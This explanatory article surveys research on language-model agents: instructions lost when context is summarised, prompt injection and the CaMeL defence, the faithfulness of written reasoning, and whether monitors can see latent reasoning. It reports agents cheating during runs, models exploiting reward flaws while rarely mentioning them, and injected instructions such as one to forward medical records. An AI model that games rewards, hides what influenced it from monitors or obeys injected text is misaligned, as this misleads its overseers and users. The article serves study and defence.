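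Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on the tasks themselves whether the harness summarised early or late. The agents could continue by rereading their code on disk, but the rules existed only in the context. An agent can therefore lose the rules for how to pursue its goal while still knowing what to build. The lost rules did not explain when agents began to cheat in these runs, because the cheating started before the first summary.

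Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The first summary after each instruction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. For the dentist's assistant, this would mean remembering to text Maya but forgetting the instruction not to mention the treatment.

When a model loses a specific instruction, it may do what is usual instead. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this with 20 project decisions that departed from common practice, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of three. After three rounds of summarising, the model still followed 46% of them. The output looked competent, so only someone who remembered the original decision would have noticed the change.

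Summaries can also damage the task itself. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 200 tasks in web research, software and office work that had been solved in all three trial runs before any summarising. After summarising, average accuracy was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Part of the drop may come from the selection, since an agent that solves a task three times can still fail on the fourth attempt. The tasks also differ from those of Salle and colleagues, whose agents could recover most of their progress from files. A harness can reduce the risk by storing the user's request and rules separately and adding them word for word after every summary.

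### Whether stored sentences are beliefs and desires

People naturally say that an assistant "wants" to move the appointment and "believes" that Maya can drive on Tuesday. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that such statements can be literally true of language agents, systems that combine a model with stored observations, goals and plans. Its main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. In its written description, one agent wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

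Their argument covers several theories of mind. Under representationalism, which holds that beliefs and desires are internal representations with the right causes and effects, it goes as follows:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if it has internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and work roughly as everyday psychology expects. This condition comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.
2. A language agent's memory contains sentences, and sentences have meaning.
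3. These sentences cause behaviour, because the harness gives them to the model when the agent plans.
4. The behaviour fits everyday psychology. The agent acts in ways that would achieve what its stored goals describe if its stored observations were true.
5. The agent therefore has beliefs and desires.

The first premise is controversial. Some philosophers hold that a full belief or desire requires a disposition to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be a borderline case at best. Others define belief by how human cognition works, and might exclude a system built so differently. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require consciousness. They add that theories based only on dispositions to act support their conclusion, since the party planner's behaviour is hard to explain without its goal.

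The second premise is easy to accept, and an engineer can test the third by editing a note. If "Maya can drive on Tuesdays" becomes "Maya can drive on Wednesdays" and the assistant books a Wednesday, the note influenced the action. Whether the fourth holds depends on the agent. An agent that states the right goal but doesn't sell the wrong stocks fits everyday psychology less well, although people also fail to act on their goals.

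A critic can object that the stored sentences only describe beliefs and desires, so a file that contains "You want to hold a party" is not itself a desire. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that carrying information is not enough for a model to have beliefs, and that not every representation is a belief. A map, for example, represents a town but has no beliefs about it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar objection. Suppose a novelist gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires, and works out at each step what they would do. Her notes affect the plot much as an agent's memory affects its actions, yet the characters don't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the novelist's thoughts explain each thing a character does, just as a puppeteer's thoughts explain each movement of a marionette. They propose that a system has mental states of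 its own only if its behaviour can be explained without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A language agent seems to meet this condition, because the programmer who wrote the harness never thought about this particular party invitation.

This answer depends on whether the language model is part of the agent. If the model has its own thoughts about what the agent should do, the rest of the agent starts to look like a puppet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines whether models themselves have beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. This reply counters the charge that something else controls the agent, but it makes the stored sentences less central, because much of what turns them into action happens inside the model.

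Researchers can measure goal drift without resolving any of this. Arike and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating an agent as if it had goals when this helps predict its behaviour, and they make no claim about its inner states.

### Instructions and data in one channel

An agent that takes its goal from text can end up following instructions that didn't come from its user. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's.

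The attack is possible because a language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show which part came from the system prompt, the user or a tool, but the network uses the whole sequence to compute the next token. Developers train the model to give the user's instructions priority over a web page's, but this is a tendency, and the network has no separate input that could enforce it. Database programs can avoid a similar problem by sending a command and its data separately, so the database never treats a customer's name as a command.

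Training helps, but the tests of conflicting instructions show that its effects can be uneven. In the study by Saebo and colleagues, coding agents also changed their behaviour because of comments in files, even though those comments had no authority over the system prompt. Stronger training might make this rarer but would not guarantee that it never happens.

Another approach is to design the harness so that untrusted text cannot choose the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this with a system called CaMeL. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted content but has no tools, so it can only return information such as a date. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks calls that break a security policy.

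If the practice's email contained a hidden instruction to forward the user's medical records, the second model might be misled, but it could not call `send_message`. The program would still contain only the steps the first model wrote for moving the appointment and texting Maya.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and it used more tokens. In some of the failed tasks, security conflicts with what the user wants, which is for the agent to follow instructions it finds in a document. "Do what the practice's email asks" is a reasonable request, but the first model cannot plan for it without knowing what the email says.

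The separation also doesn't ensure that the data is true. An email with a false appointment time could still send the user to the practice on the wrong day. Approval for important actions is therefore still useful, especially if the harness shows where a proposed value came from.

### Whether written reasoning causes the action

Before moving the appointment, the assistant might write, "Tuesday at 15:00 suits Maya, so I'll book that." A user could easily take this as the reason for the booking. But the model generated both the sentence and the tool call, and it might have made the same call without the sentence. Three properties of written reasoning are easy to confuse:

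- It is faithful if it reflects the factors that actually led to the action.
- It is useful to the model if the model does worse without it.
- It is informative to a reader if it helps someone detect or predict what the model does.

If the assistant picks Tuesday because that slot is first on the list, but writes that Tuesday suits Maya, its stated reasoning isn't faithful. The reasoning may still be useful, since having Maya's name in the context could make the assistant more likely to text her. It could also be informative, if assistants that write such sentences usually go on to send the message.

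Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer by altering that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model answer. If the reasoning determines the answer, a mistake should often change the answer. How often the answer changed varied widely between tasks, so on some tasks the model largely reached its answer without relying on the written reasoning.

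In a more recent comparison, Salle and colleagues deleted an agent's earlier reasoning during long jobs, before it wrote a summary. On tasks that required reproducing a machine-learning paper, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. The test used only three papers, with two runs of each. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 needed information recorded in its reasoning, much as ReAct's written thoughts helped PaLM keep track of household tasks, but it does not show that the reasoning fully explained why the model acted.

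Researchers test faithfulness more directly by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a statement that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model changes its answer to B when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

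In the same research, models trained in environments with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases. In most of the environments, they mentioned the flaw in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a reader relying on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of these cases.

Given these results, if a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Written reasoning isn't always a poor guide, though. A model can adopt a hinted answer without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write the hint down, but it may be unable to complete a task that requires twenty calculations without recording some of them.

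### Reasoning that is not written in words

A model can also reason without producing readable text. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal lists of numbers back into itself for several steps instead of converting each step into a token. This usually takes fewer steps than written reasoning, but it leaves no text to check.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared the two kinds of reasoning in versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The hint was always the correct answer, presented as the user's opinion. Two of the models reasoned latently, and one of these, SIM-CoT, was also trained to connect each latent step with a written one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics and common-sense questions.

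| Model | Mathematics, no hint | Mathematics, hint | Common sense, no hint | Common sense, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Written reasoning | 61.9 | 58.7 | 62.9 | 86.4 |
| Latent reasoning, CODI | 55.5 | 30.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Latent reasoning, SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 29.5 | 64.4 | 66.4 |

On math questions, the latent models did much worse when the question included the correct answer as a hint, probably because the extra sentence confused them. Because these models were not using the hints, the researchers trained all the models to use them. Each model then scored above 93% with a hint and about the same as before without one.

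The researchers next tried to detect which answers depended on a hint. An answer counted as dependent only if the model gave it with the hint and gave a different one without it, which excluded cases where the model would have been right anyway. The detectors had to identify the dependent answers from the hinted run alone. Some used the model's text, some used an approximate translation of its latent steps into words, and one used the network's internal activity as it produced the answer.

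The detector that used internal activity was the most consistent across tasks and kinds of reasoning. In mathematics, detectors that used the written reasoning could do about as well, often because the reasoning contradicted the answer. For example, a model might write calculations that lead to 52 and then answer 60, the number the user suggested. Such reasoning is useful to a detector even though it never mentions the suggestion and did not produce the answer.

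Common-sense questions produce fewer of these contradictions because many explanations can support the same answer. Training a detector on latent steps translated into words closed the gap in mathematics, but not on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detection depended more on the task and on access to the network's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. The models were very small and had been trained to rely on hints, so larger models that pick up such habits on their own may behave differently.

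A developer can measure activity inside its own model, but a customer who reaches the model through a provider's interface normally cannot. If the dentist's assistant switched to latent reasoning, its developer might still detect some hidden influences on its choices, while the dental practice would see only the tool calls, their results and the final reply.
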